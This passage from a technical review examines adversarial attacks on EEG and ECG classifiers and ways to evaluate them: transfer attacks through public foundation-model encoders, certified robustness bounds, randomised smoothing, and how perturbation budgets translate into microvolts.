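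### Why accuracy can fall far below chance

In the same-person imagery test, the attack reduced the accuracy of the linear-probing victim built on CBraMod from 50.2% to 1.39%. Guessing among four classes would give 25%. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 504 trials, with 253 correct before the attack and seven after.

Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack uses the true label to push each trial away from the correct class. A perfect attack would reduce accuracy to 0%, as a version of SW-ProxyCE with momentum did for LaBraM in the same test.

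With two classes, a score far below 50% means that the attack has flipped most predictions. Anyone who knew this could flip the Neuro-GPT seizure detector's predictions back and reach a balanced accuracy of about 93%. This works because the perturbation is computed from the true label, so the perturbed signal contains information about that label.

An attacker who lacks the true label could use the class of the nearest prototype instead, but when this guess is wrong, the perturbation might help the victim model classify the trial correctly. The attacker could also push every trial toward one chosen output, such as "no seizure", which requires no label. Cong and colleagues tested neither approach.

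### Was the comparison attack weak?

The task-agnostic attack looks about a quarter as strong as SW-ProxyCE by loss in balanced accuracy, but about half as strong by attack success rate (22.3% against 43.7%), which counts only trials that were classified correctly before the attack. Because the task-agnostic attack ignores the classes, it also corrects some misclassified trials, which offsets part of the loss in balanced accuracy.

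The one-step version, FGSM, also starts where its gradient is zero. It tries to reduce the similarity between the altered and original features, and that similarity is at its maximum for the unaltered trial. Unless the attack starts from a slightly different point, FGSM follows the signs of rounding errors. PGD takes many steps and avoids this problem after the first one, but the PGD version of the task-agnostic attack lowered balanced accuracy by only 6.8 points on average, so the zero gradient explains little of the gap.

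### Which parts of the attack matter

Cong and colleagues compared several versions of the attack on motor imagery data from new people. The table shows the loss of balanced accuracy in percentage points, first for linear probing and then for full fine-tuning.

| Attack | LaBraM | Neuro-GPT | CBraMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move features towards the nearest wrong class | 5.1 / 1.8 | 8.6 / 5.4 | 11.4 / 0.9 |
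| Train a classifier on the reference trials | 15.6 / 10.1 | 12.4 / 7.2 | 4.3 / 2.9 |
| Prototypes without rescaling | 18.6 / 12.3 | 15.6 / 8.1 | 23.7 / 3.7 |
| Prototypes with ordinary rescaling | 9.8 / 6.3 | 18.6 / 11.1 | 31.4 / 4.6 |
| Prototypes with shrinkage (SW-ProxyCE) | 24.4 / 15.3 | 25.7 / 16.3 | 31.9 / 6.8 |

Averaged over the six victims, ordinary rescaling did no better than unscaled prototypes (13.6 points against 13.7), while rescaling with shrinkage reached 20.1. Part of that gain comes from subtracting the overall average and keeping only the directions in which the reference trials vary. At ρ = 1 the method does only this, because every direction has the same scale, and it still reached 17.8 points. Pulfer and colleagues likewise found that image features need centring before their cosine similarities are informative.

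The number of reference trials mattered more. With one trial per class and no rescaling, the victim models lost between 2.4 and 19.3 points. Increasing the number from 20 to 100 per class raised the average loss from 20.1 to 30.3 points, so an evaluator with plenty of labelled data has no reason to stop at 20.

Cong and colleagues repeated the attack with ten random choices of reference trials to check how much the result depended on chance. The average loss was 18.7 points, slightly less than in the main run, and the standard deviation for individual victims ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 points. They used the same trained victims throughout, so the check does not cover random variation in training.

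A further test took the references from another dataset, with different people, equipment and electrodes. The attacker used 74 trials per class from one person in BCI Competition III, and the six victims lost 16.7 points on average. References from the victim's own dataset caused a loss of 20.1 points, but with only 20 trials per class, so the difference between the two results understates the effect of changing datasets. With 74 trials per class from the same dataset, the loss would probably be between 20.1 and 30.3 points, so changing datasets seems to weaken the attack by somewhere between 3 and 14 points.

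Cong and colleagues also replaced the single FGSM step with PGD and with a momentum-based attack. The table gives the mean balanced accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Optimiser | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.5 | 49.5 | 37.5 |
| PGD | 20.1 | 48.6 | 34.4 |
| Momentum | 19.9 | 47.6 | 33.7 |

Extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the public encoder, so they helped mainly against linear probing, where the victim model still contains that encoder unchanged. The paper does not report the number or size of the steps, so longer runs might work better.

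No optimiser was strongest in every case. FGSM at ε = 0.1 reduced one CBraMod victim's accuracy to 1.4%, while PGD reduced it only to 12.9%. Doubling ε to 0.2 made FGSM less effective, leaving accuracy at 13.9%, even though the larger limit still allows the perturbations found at 0.1. An evaluator should run all versions of the attack and score them jointly.

### The missing white-box attack

Cong and colleagues report no white-box attack on their victim models, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuned models resist perturbations better or merely have gradients that differ more from the public encoder's.

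Pulfer and colleagues' measure of relative efficiency would help interpret the transfer results. It gives the accuracy lost under the test attack as a percentage of the accuracy lost under a white-box attack. For fine-tuned victims and new people, SW-ProxyCE lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 47.6%. If a white-box attack at the same ε left 0% accuracy, the relative efficiency would be 16%, which would point to poor transfer. If it left 40%, the relative efficiency would be 54%, which would point to a more robust victim.

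The published figures still give a lower limit on how SW-ProxyCE compares with a white-box attack, because no attack can reduce accuracy below zero. On average across all configurations, SW-ProxyCE caused at least 55% of the accuracy loss that a white-box attack would cause against linear probing, and at least 22% against full fine-tuning.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) did include the white-box comparison in their image study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 classifiers on public encoders and attacked them. An attack that used only the encoder and ignored the classes was nearly as strong as a white-box attack. They also report that it beat a black-box attack, but the black-box attack was allowed only ten queries per image, so this comparison shows little.

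The class-free attack on EEG did much less damage to accuracy. EEG features may carry so much information about the person and the recording session that an attack can move them a long way without crossing a class boundary. If so, evaluators of EEG models should not rely on a class-free attack, even though it works well on images.

In Arakelyan and colleagues' tests on images, full fine-tuning also substantially weakened attacks from surrogates trained on the same encoder, but models with only their last layers trained were easy to attack.

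### Testing a defended model through its encoder

Cong and colleagues attacked only undefended models, so their results don't show that this attack would break a defence, but they do give good reason to include it when testing any defended model built on a public encoder. The attack takes its gradients from the undefended public weights, so a defence cannot mask them. If it succeeds on a trial where the white-box attack at the same ε failed, the evaluator should look for gradient masking.

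The way to run the test depends on where the defence sits:

- If a cleaning step precedes the encoder, the evaluator should include that step in the attack, with BPDA if it is not differentiable.
- If the developer froze the encoder and trained only the head adversarially, the attacker still has exact gradients for every feature. The defence can only change how much the head relies on each one.
- If adversarial training changed the encoder, the evaluator should attack through the public version and also through a copy that they have adversarially trained themselves. In Fenaux and colleagues' image experiments, defended surrogates worked better against defended victims.

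The evaluator can also attack features from earlier blocks of the encoder. Širca and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of each block in two EEG encoders, before and after fine-tuning. The two accuracies were similar in the early blocks and usually diverged in the middle and later ones. This suggests that fine-tuned models keep much of the early processing, though nobody has shown that perturbations aimed at those blocks transfer better on EEG.

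### Noise and missing channels are a different test

Širca and colleagues also benchmarked the robustness of EEG foundation models, but with non-adversarial disturbances. They fine-tuned six encoders on clean data from ten datasets, then added random noise or removed channels at test time and compared the results with EEGNet's. They leave open whether adversarial training would help.

With noise about three times as powerful as the signal (−5 dB), the encoder BrainOmni lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy on average, while EEGNet lost 11.9 and the other encoders lost between 12.4 and 20.1. These averages exclude one encoder that had failed to learn most of the tasks and two sleep datasets with very few channels. When each channel had a 50% chance of being set to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, at 12.8 points. Deleting those channels instead reduced its loss to 2.4 points, so most of the original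 loss came from how the model handles zeros.

Pulfer and colleagues distinguish "robustness", which is resistance to ordinary disturbances, from "security", which is resistance to deliberate attacks, and found an image encoder that was robust but not secure. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for auditing EEG seizure detectors, likewise tests resistance to noise and adversarial attacks separately.

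The tests disturb the signal by very different amounts. An FGSM perturbation of 0.1 on a standardised signal has a hundredth of the signal's power. The noise at −5 dB has about 300 times the perturbation's power, but its direction is random.

The two tests can also rank encoders differently. In Širca and colleagues' noise test, LaBraM lost 12.4 points and CBraMod lost 18.1. Under SW-ProxyCE, fine-tuned victim models lost an average of 20.5 points when built on LaBraM and 7.8 when built on CBraMod. The datasets differ, and fine-tuning may have moved CBraMod's gradients further from those of its public version, so the smaller loss does not show that CBraMod is more secure.

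## What mathematical guarantees add

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer on a given trial, provides a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of trials that the classifier gets right and that also have such a proof, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon).$$

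Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 trials right under attack, and a certificate covers 25 of those 60. Robust accuracy is then between 25% and 60%, and the remaining 35 of the 60 trials are undecided. The two bounds are comparable only if they refer to the same victim model, norm and processing stage.

A trial can stay undecided because either the attack or the certificate was weak. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a safe trial. Exact methods are too slow for large networks, so most certificates are conservative.

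### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe trial

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast its raw class scores $z$ can change:

$$\|z(X+\delta)-z(X)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{for all } X \text{ and } \delta .$$

With a Euclidean budget ε, the scores can move by at most $L\varepsilon$. To change the label, the attacker has to close the margin $\gamma=z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i$. The most efficient way is to lower the true class's score by some amount $a$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. This closes the margin by $2a$ and moves the scores by $\sqrt2\,a$ in Euclidean norm. Setting $\sqrt2\,a=L\varepsilon$ gives $2a=\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, so the prediction is safe if

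$$\gamma>\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \varepsilon<r=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, a margin $\gamma$ of 2 and a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 10 give a certified radius $r$ of 0.14. Multiplying all scores by 1,000, which can make PGD fail, leaves the radius unchanged because $\gamma$ and $L$ grow by the same factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Once $L$ is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

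Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes can give a larger radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides each score difference $z_y-z_i$ by its own Lipschitz constant, which is never more than $\sqrt2\,L$, and takes the smallest result as the radius.

A good value for $L$ is hard to find. The simplest upper bound is the product of each layer's maximum stretch factor. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The bound is 10 × 10 = 100, but the two layers together leave the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius would be 100 times smaller than the one the true constant gives.

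### Bindra's audit of nine subjects

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) applied a product bound to EEGNet on dataset 2a of BCI Competition IV. Each of the nine people had their own network, trained on one session and tested on another. Bindra also attacked two classical decoders, CSP with a linear classifier and filter-bank CSP, which applies CSP in eight frequency bands. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and two restarts. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

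| ε | EEGNet (59.4% clean) | CSP (58.6% clean) | Filter-bank CSP (61.7% clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.10 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 33.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.50 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 43.4 |
| 1.00 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |

Bindra ran two checks at each budget. The first confirmed that the observed scores moved by at most $L\varepsilon$ for all nine people at every budget. The second applied the margin rule above and certified no trials at any budget above zero.

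EEGNet passed the output-movement check at ε = 0.25 even though its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7%. If $L$ is a valid upper bound, the scores cannot move by more than $L\varepsilon$, so even a network that guessed at random would pass. If $L$ were 1,000, the check would allow the scores to move by 250 at this budget, even though a movement of 2 might change the label. The check can reveal a mistake in the calculation of $L$, but it does not test whether the predicted labels are correct.

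Bindra explains this distinction and calls the result "a gap, not a contradiction". The paper's broader claim, that certificates can pass while accuracy collapses, applies only to the output-movement check. The margin rule does concern correctness, but it certified nothing, so it gave no false assurance. In the audit, this certificate was therefore too loose to be useful. EEGNet's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is between 0% and 33.7%, which the attack alone had already established.

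Bindra also concludes that the gap is independent of architecture, because PGD damaged the classical decoders too. But the audit computed no certificates for those decoders, so this is evidence that different architectures are vulnerable, not that their certificates would be equally uninformative.

A global Lipschitz constant would not work for CSP, because the logarithm of a signal's power becomes infinitely steep as the power approaches zero, but a single trial can still be certified. Suppose one CSP output has root-mean-square amplitude $s$, and a perturbation added after the band-pass filter changes each sample of that output by at most $c=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ holds the channel weights and $\varepsilon$ is a maximum-norm budget. If $c<s$, the change in the logarithm of the output's power lies between $2\ln(1-c/s)$ and $2\ln(1+c/s)$. Adding up the worst changes across all outputs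 gives a lower bound on the linear classifier's margin.

If 22 weights have equal size and their squares add up to 1, $c$ is 0.23 at ε = 0.05. For an output with amplitude 1, the log-power can fall by at most 0.53 or rise by at most 0.42. For an output with amplitude 0.1, the bound allows the attacker to cancel the signal completely, so the log-power has no lower limit.

#### Which norm did the attack use?

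Bindra does not state which norm the PGD budget uses. The paper specifies a Euclidean norm only for the random perturbations in the output-movement test, but the PGD results also fit a Euclidean budget better than a maximum-norm one. Rehman and Shafique's attack on EEGNet, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.005, reduced accuracy to 22.8%. In a trial with 22,000 entries, a perturbation of that size has a Euclidean norm of up to 0.74. Bindra's EEGNet kept 17.2% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and 3.0% at ε = 1, which is roughly consistent with Rehman and Shafique's result if ε is a Euclidean norm.

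If Bindra's ε were a maximum-norm limit, the network would have kept 33.7% accuracy against changes 50 times as large as Rehman and Shafique's, which would suggest a weak attack. The certified share is zero whether ε limits the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm, because every perturbation within the Euclidean limit is also within the maximum-norm limit, and the larger set is at least as hard to certify.

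### Tighter guarantees for EEG and ECG

*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a useful certificate requires a network with a known Lipschitz constant and a large enough certified radius. In *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023) build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. The developer chooses the limit, and a formula converts unconstrained parameters into weights that satisfy it, so ordinary gradient training still works.

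The method limits how much the whole network's scores can change when the input changes, instead of multiplying limits for separate layers. This leaves the network more freedom to fit the data. Pauli and colleagues trained such networks on the MIT-BIH heartbeat data and report improved robustness. A very low limit can reduce accuracy because it forces the network to give similar signals similar scores.

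For each trial, formal verification software calculates a region for each layer that contains every value a perturbed input could produce there. These regions are usually larger than necessary, and the excess grows from layer to layer. If the final region lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the software certifies the trial.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, made networks easier to verify by setting many of their weights to zero. Their method goes layer by layer, minimising the total size of the weights while preserving the network's labels on the validation data. They tested it on seizure detection from EEG (CHB-MIT) and arrhythmia detection from ECG (MIT-BIH), using a separate network for each patient, and verified the networks with two programs, ERAN and SafeDeep.

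| | CHB-MIT (EEG) | MIT-BIH (ECG) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 23 | 14 |
| Inputs per trial | 2,048 | 320 |
| Largest maximum-norm budget | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Clean accuracy, original network | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Clean accuracy, sparse network | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest gain in verified trials, ERAN | 9 times | 34 times |
| Largest gain in verified trials, SafeDeep | 24 times | 30 times |

These guarantees on real EEG are non-zero, but the ratios can make them look stronger than they are. On images of handwritten digits, the largest gain was 76-fold, from 0.5% to 38% of samples. For EEG, the sparse networks' share cannot exceed 100%, so a 24-fold gain means SafeDeep could verify at most about 4% of trials for the original networks at that budget. Baninajjar and colleagues show the actual shares only in graphs. They do not say how they scaled the EEG, so the budget of 0.01 is hard to compare with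 budgets in other studies.

The sparse networks might be more robust, or they might only be easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues found evidence of both when they used an exact verification program on a small digit classifier. They ran 1,800 checks, each testing whether a permitted perturbation could cause an image to be misclassified as one particular wrong class. With a limit of ten minutes per sample, the program left 954 checks undecided for the original network and 288 for the sparse one. In 269 cases, it proved the sparse network robust where the original was not.

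Some formal guarantees compare two networks without certifying either. In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) prove for individual trials that one network is right whenever another is, for every perturbation within a budget. This could be useful for wearable devices that run a compressed version of a network. If the original network is certified for a trial, and the compressed one is proven right whenever the original is, the compressed network is certified for that trial too.

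On CHB-MIT, with budgets up to 0.002, proofs that the original network was right whenever its pruned, quantised or distilled version was right succeeded more often than proofs of the reverse. Such proofs do not transfer a certificate from the original to the compressed network on the device. The same paper reports certified accuracy for three image classifiers. At its largest budget, certified accuracy was 17% with ordinary training and 29% or 87% with adversarial training, depending on the training budget. Adversarial training can therefore produce robustness that is not just the result of a weak test attack.

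### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any base classifier $f$. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a trial, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If $p$ is the probability that $f$ returns this label on a noisy copy, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

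$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),\qquad p>\tfrac12,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof considers the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same $p$. This turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the noise by $\delta$ lowers its probability of returning the original label to

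$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<r$. Every other base classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of 0.1 in each of 22,000 inputs has a Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √22,000 = 14.8, about 46 times as large. A perturbation of norm 0.32 spread evenly over the trial would change each input by only about 0.002. Smoothing can therefore give a valid Euclidean guarantee that covers almost none of the maximum-norm budgets common in EEG papers.

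More computation helps only a little. The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound on $p$ in the formula. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Certifying a norm of 14.8 with that many copies would require noise almost four times as large as a standardised EEG signal.

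Smaller budgets are more realistic. A maximum-norm limit of 0.005 corresponds to a Euclidean norm of 0.74, which smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$ can certify if $p$ is at least 99.85%. The base classifier would have to be very robust to noise, probably through training on noisy trials. In Bindra's disturbance tests, Gaussian noise at a severity of 0.25 lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 16 points.

The formula needs a top probability above one half, which may be a problem for four-class EEG tasks. Cohen and colleagues' general version also uses the second-highest probability $p_2$:

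$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big].$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version can give a positive radius even when $p$ is below one half. For example, the radius is 0.09 when the two highest class probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20 and $\sigma=0.25$.

Larger certified radii usually come with lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but only 44% and 12% at a radius of 3. Certification was also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. EEGNet is much smaller, so it would run faster, and an evaluator can compute certificates offline.

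The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the device must also classify noisy copies of each input. The matching upper bound on robust accuracy must come from an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack on the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

*Position* (2025), whose full title includes the warning that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", describes these guarantees as covering additive perturbations. If a certificate guarantees a radius $r$ after Euclidean alignment with a fixed matrix, the guaranteed radius before alignment is $r\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance matrix. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier alignment example, reduces the radius tenfold.

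Recent biosignal studies offer little evidence on how well randomised smoothing works as a certificate. Jia and Liao call it "certified" in their 2025 ECG comparison but report no noise level, radius or certified accuracy.

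## Which perturbations to allow, and how large

An attack searches for perturbations within a set budget, and a robustness certificate applies to every perturbation within its budget. The results of both therefore depend on which changes to the signal the budget allows.

### From ε to microvolts

Suppose two EEG channels have standard deviations of 10 and 40 microvolts (µV), and the system divides each channel by its own standard deviation. A maximum-norm budget of ε = 0.1 after this step allows changes of up to 1 µV on the first channel and 4 µV on the second. If the system instead divides both channels by their pooled standard deviation of about 29 µV, the same ε allows up to 2.9 µV on each.

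The perturbation limit in microvolts also depends on which recording supplies the standard deviation. If a channel's standard deviation is 10 µV in the training session and 20 µV in the test session, ε = 0.1 means 1 µV with the training value and 2 µV with the test value.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) used ε = 0.2 on three datasets, each scaled differently. They divided the P300 data by 10, so 0.2 means 2 µV if the recording is in microvolts. On the feedback data, it means 0.2 standard deviations. They scaled the motor imagery data by a running estimate of its standard deviation, so the voltage limit changes during the recording.

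Two budgets can also use different norms. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a P300 speller with ε = 0.5, where ε is the Euclidean norm of the change to a 350-millisecond piece of one channel. At 240 samples per second, the piece has 84 samples, so the root-mean-square (RMS) change is 0.5/√84 ≈ 0.055 on the standardised signal. This is close to the ε of 0.05 in other EEG papers, although 0.5 is ten times as large.

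They also report the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels, which by the usual definition is

$$\mathrm{SPR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{RMS of the signal}}{\text{RMS of the perturbation}} .$$

At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, the perturbation's RMS amplitude is 10% of the signal's, and at 25 dB it is 5.6%. The ratio depends on the time window used to calculate it. For one person, the same perturbation measured 20.8 dB over the periods it covered and 25.8 dB over the whole trial.

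### Budgets set after Euclidean alignment

Euclidean alignment mixes the channels, so a limit on the aligned signal does not translate into a separate limit for each electrode. Let $\Sigma$ be the average covariance matrix per time sample. A perturbation $\tilde\delta$ of the aligned signal corresponds to

$$\delta=\Sigma^{1/2}\,\tilde\delta$$

in the raw recording. If the two channels in the example are uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ contains just the standard deviations 10 and 40, and ε = 0.1 again allows 1 and 4 µV. With a correlation of 0.8, the matrices are

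$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}100&320\\320&1600\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}7.3&6.9\\6.9&39.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

An aligned perturbation of +0.1 in both rows then changes the raw channels by 1.4 and 4.6 µV. With +0.1 in the first row and −0.1 in the second, the changes are 0.04 and −3.3 µV. The budget allows larger raw changes in directions where the recorded signal is strong than in directions where it is weak.

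When the budget is set after alignment, the largest permitted change on a channel with standard deviation $s$ lies between $\varepsilon s$ and $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon s$, where $C$ is the number of channels, because each row of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ has Euclidean norm $s$. With 22 channels and ε = 0.1, the limit on the 10 µV channel could be anywhere from 1 to 4.7 µV. Authors could remove this uncertainty by publishing the resulting range in microvolts.

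Two papers could report the same alignment method and the same ε, yet use perturbations that differ by a factor of 32 relative to the signal, if only one paper's code divides by the number of time samples. The alignment formula in the first section does not. For trials of 1,000 samples, it gives aligned entries with a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so ε = 0.1 is about three times the size of the signal. Code that does divide by the number of samples gives entries with a standard deviation of about 1, so the same ε is a tenth of the signal.

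### What later processing does to a perturbation

If the attack enters before the band-pass filter, the classifier receives only what the filter lets through. Suppose the filter passes 4 to 40 Hz and the signal is sampled 250 times per second. A perturbation that changes sign at every sample oscillates at 125 Hz, so the filter removes nearly all of it. A perturbation with a random sign at each sample spreads its energy evenly from 0 to 125 Hz, so about 29% of its energy, or 54% of its amplitude, survives. A 10 Hz oscillation passes almost unchanged.

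An attack that doesn't account for the filter may fail because filtering removes the perturbation, even if the classifier is vulnerable. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues kept their perturbations within the frequency range that the victim model uses.

A budget set after the filter has the opposite problem, because it allows inputs that no recording could produce. A four-second trial filtered to 4–40 Hz has about 2 × 36 × 4 = 288 independent values per channel, but an attacker who works after the filter can choose all 1,000 samples freely. Setting the budget there is right if the attacker can alter preprocessed data before it reaches the classifier, but it overstates what someone who can only affect the electrodes can do.

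Subtracting the average of all channels cancels any signal added equally to every channel. Standardising each trial removes constant offsets and uniform changes in amplitude, but has little effect on other small perturbations. For example, adding an uncorrelated 1 µV perturbation to a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV raises the standard deviation to 10.05 µV, so standardisation shrinks everything by an extra 0.5%. Only a perturbation about as strong as the signal changes the scale much. At equal strength, the signal shrinks to 71% of its usual size.

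### Smooth perturbations for ECG

Under a maximum-norm budget, gradient attacks tend to move each sample by the full +ε or −ε, so the perturbation can jump by 2ε between neighbouring samples. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) notes that PGD leaves physiologically implausible square-wave artefacts in the ECG.

They therefore smoothed the perturbation with Gaussian kernels during the attack. Several of the ECG defence papers used this attack, called SAP. If a kernel's weights are positive and add up to one, each smoothed value is a weighted average of values between −ε and ε, so it stays within the budget. A kernel with a standard deviation of five samples, at 250 samples per second, keeps 45% of the amplitude at 10 Hz and almost nothing at 40 Hz.

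Han and colleagues found that small perturbations can make a very accurate network misclassify a normal heart rhythm as atrial fibrillation with high certainty, according to the review *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*.

Wiedeman and Wang attacked their ECG ensembles with both PGD and SAP at equal values of ε. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

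| Ensemble | PGD, ε = 50 | SAP, ε = 50 | PGD, ε = 100 | SAP, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Decorrelated | 26.6 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 58.2 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 60.1 | 64.8 | 26.7 | 33.5 |

Requiring smooth perturbations weakened the attack on the ordinary ensemble by only about five points at ε = 50. It also changed which defence did best at that ε, from the combined method in the last row under PGD to adversarial training alone under SAP.

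At ε = 100, SAP reduced the decorrelated ensemble's accuracy more than PGD did. If both attacks stayed within the same limit, PGD failed to find some perturbations that cause errors. Both attacks targeted only one of the three networks, so the gap may reflect differences in how well their perturbations transferred to the other two.

### Perturbations fixed in advance

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the tester computes once and adds to every trial. Unlike PGD, this does not require the complete trial in advance. Liu and colleagues looked for the pattern $v$ that makes the correct labels least probable on average:

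$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{y_n}(X_n+v).$$

Here $p_{y_n}$ is the probability the classifier gives to the label of trial $n$. They used predicted labels instead of the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested fixed patterns, or templates, on two kinds of speller. One recognises the P300 response to flashing rows and columns of letters, and the other recognises which letter a person is looking at from its flicker frequency. Each template is designed to make the speller output a particular wrong character.

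*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a spatial filter instead of an added pattern. A fixed matrix $W$ replaces each channel of a trial $X$ with a weighted sum of all the channels, so the perturbation $(W-I)X$ differs between trials. The attack penalises the mean squared difference between the filtered and original signals instead of setting a limit ε.

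The next table shows results from the three studies as percentages. The scores are balanced accuracy for EEGNet and the share of correct characters for the spellers. The control is random noise, except in the last row, where it is a random filter.

| Study | Victim | Clean | Random control | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EEGNet, motor imagery | 61 | 48 | 25 |
| Liu and colleagues | EEGNet, P300 | 79 | 79 | 50 |
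| Zhang and colleagues | P300 speller, person A | 91 | 92 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flicker speller, person 26 | 90 | 88 | 3 |
| Meng and colleagues | EEGNet, motor imagery | 66 | 66 | 25 |

All five attacks reduced performance to about chance, which is 25% with four classes, 50% with two and about 3% with the spellers' 36 or 40 characters. PGD can push accuracy well below chance because it uses the true label of each trial. A fixed pattern carries no information about the label, but it can succeed by pushing every trial into the same class, which gives a balanced accuracy of exactly chance. With four classes, a score of 25% under a universal perturbation therefore means that the classifier has failed completely, not that a quarter of the trials are robust.

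The 25% in the last row is also a product of the method, because Meng and colleagues searched for the strongest penalty that still brought accuracy on validation trials down to chance. A more robust network would reach the same accuracy, but only with more distortion. The distortion required is therefore more informative than the accuracy for comparing defences against the filter attack. Meng and colleagues also did not match the distortion of the random filter to that of the adversarial one, so it is a weaker control than Zhang and colleagues' noise, which had about the same energy as their templates.

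Liu and colleagues' noise controls help to show when a budget is too large. On motor imagery, they also tested a classical pipeline of common spatial patterns and logistic regression. At ε = 0.05, its accuracy was 57% under noise and 42% to 52% under universal perturbations from three networks. At ε = 0.2, it was 27% under noise and 26% to 30% under the universal perturbations. The results at the larger budget show that the pipeline cannot cope with noise of this size, but they don't measure its weakness to carefully chosen directions.

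The attack's effect on the flicker speller varied between people. Zhang and colleagues tested the eight people with the best clean performance out of 35. The share of correct characters fell to 3% for three of them but was still 78% for person 25. Delays in adding the template quickly weakened the attack on the P300 speller, while the attack on the flicker speller still worked fairly well. An evaluator should therefore state whether a test assumes perfect timing.

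Euclidean alignment would undo part of a filter attack. Suppose every trial in a session passes through the same invertible filter $W$ before alignment. The new average covariance is $\bar R'=W\bar RW^{\top}$, and the aligned trials become

$$\bar R'^{-1/2}WX=Q\,\bar R^{-1/2}X,\qquad Q=\bar R'^{-1/2}W\bar R^{1/2},\qquad QQ^{\top}=I .$$

Alignment removes all the stretching and leaves only $Q$, a rotation or reflection of the aligned channels, which can still cause errors. For example, if $W$ only reorders the channels, then $Q=W$ and alignment does not undo the reordering. An evaluator testing an alignment-based defence should apply the filter before alignment and search for a harmful $Q$.

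### Sparse perturbations and brain maps

A sparse perturbation changes only a few time points or electrodes. In the linear example from the first section, an attacker limited to 1% of the inputs would have to change each of them by five standard deviations to have the same effect as changing every input by 0.05 standard deviations. Changes of that size would probably appear as large spikes. Sparse attacks work better when the classifier relies heavily on a small part of the trial.

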